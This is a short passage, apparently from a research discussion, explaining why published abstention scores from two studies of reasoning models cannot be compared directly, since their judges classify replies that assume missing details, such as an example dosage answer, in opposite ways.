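Comparing the published scores instead would be misleading, partly because the studies define abstention differently. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* instructs its judge to treat making assumptions as a sign of abstention, while the people who checked the judge for Gu and colleagues counted a reply that assumed a missing condition as a failure to abstain. A reply such as "Assuming she weighs 20 kg, give her 100 mg" could therefore count as abstention in the first study but not in the second.
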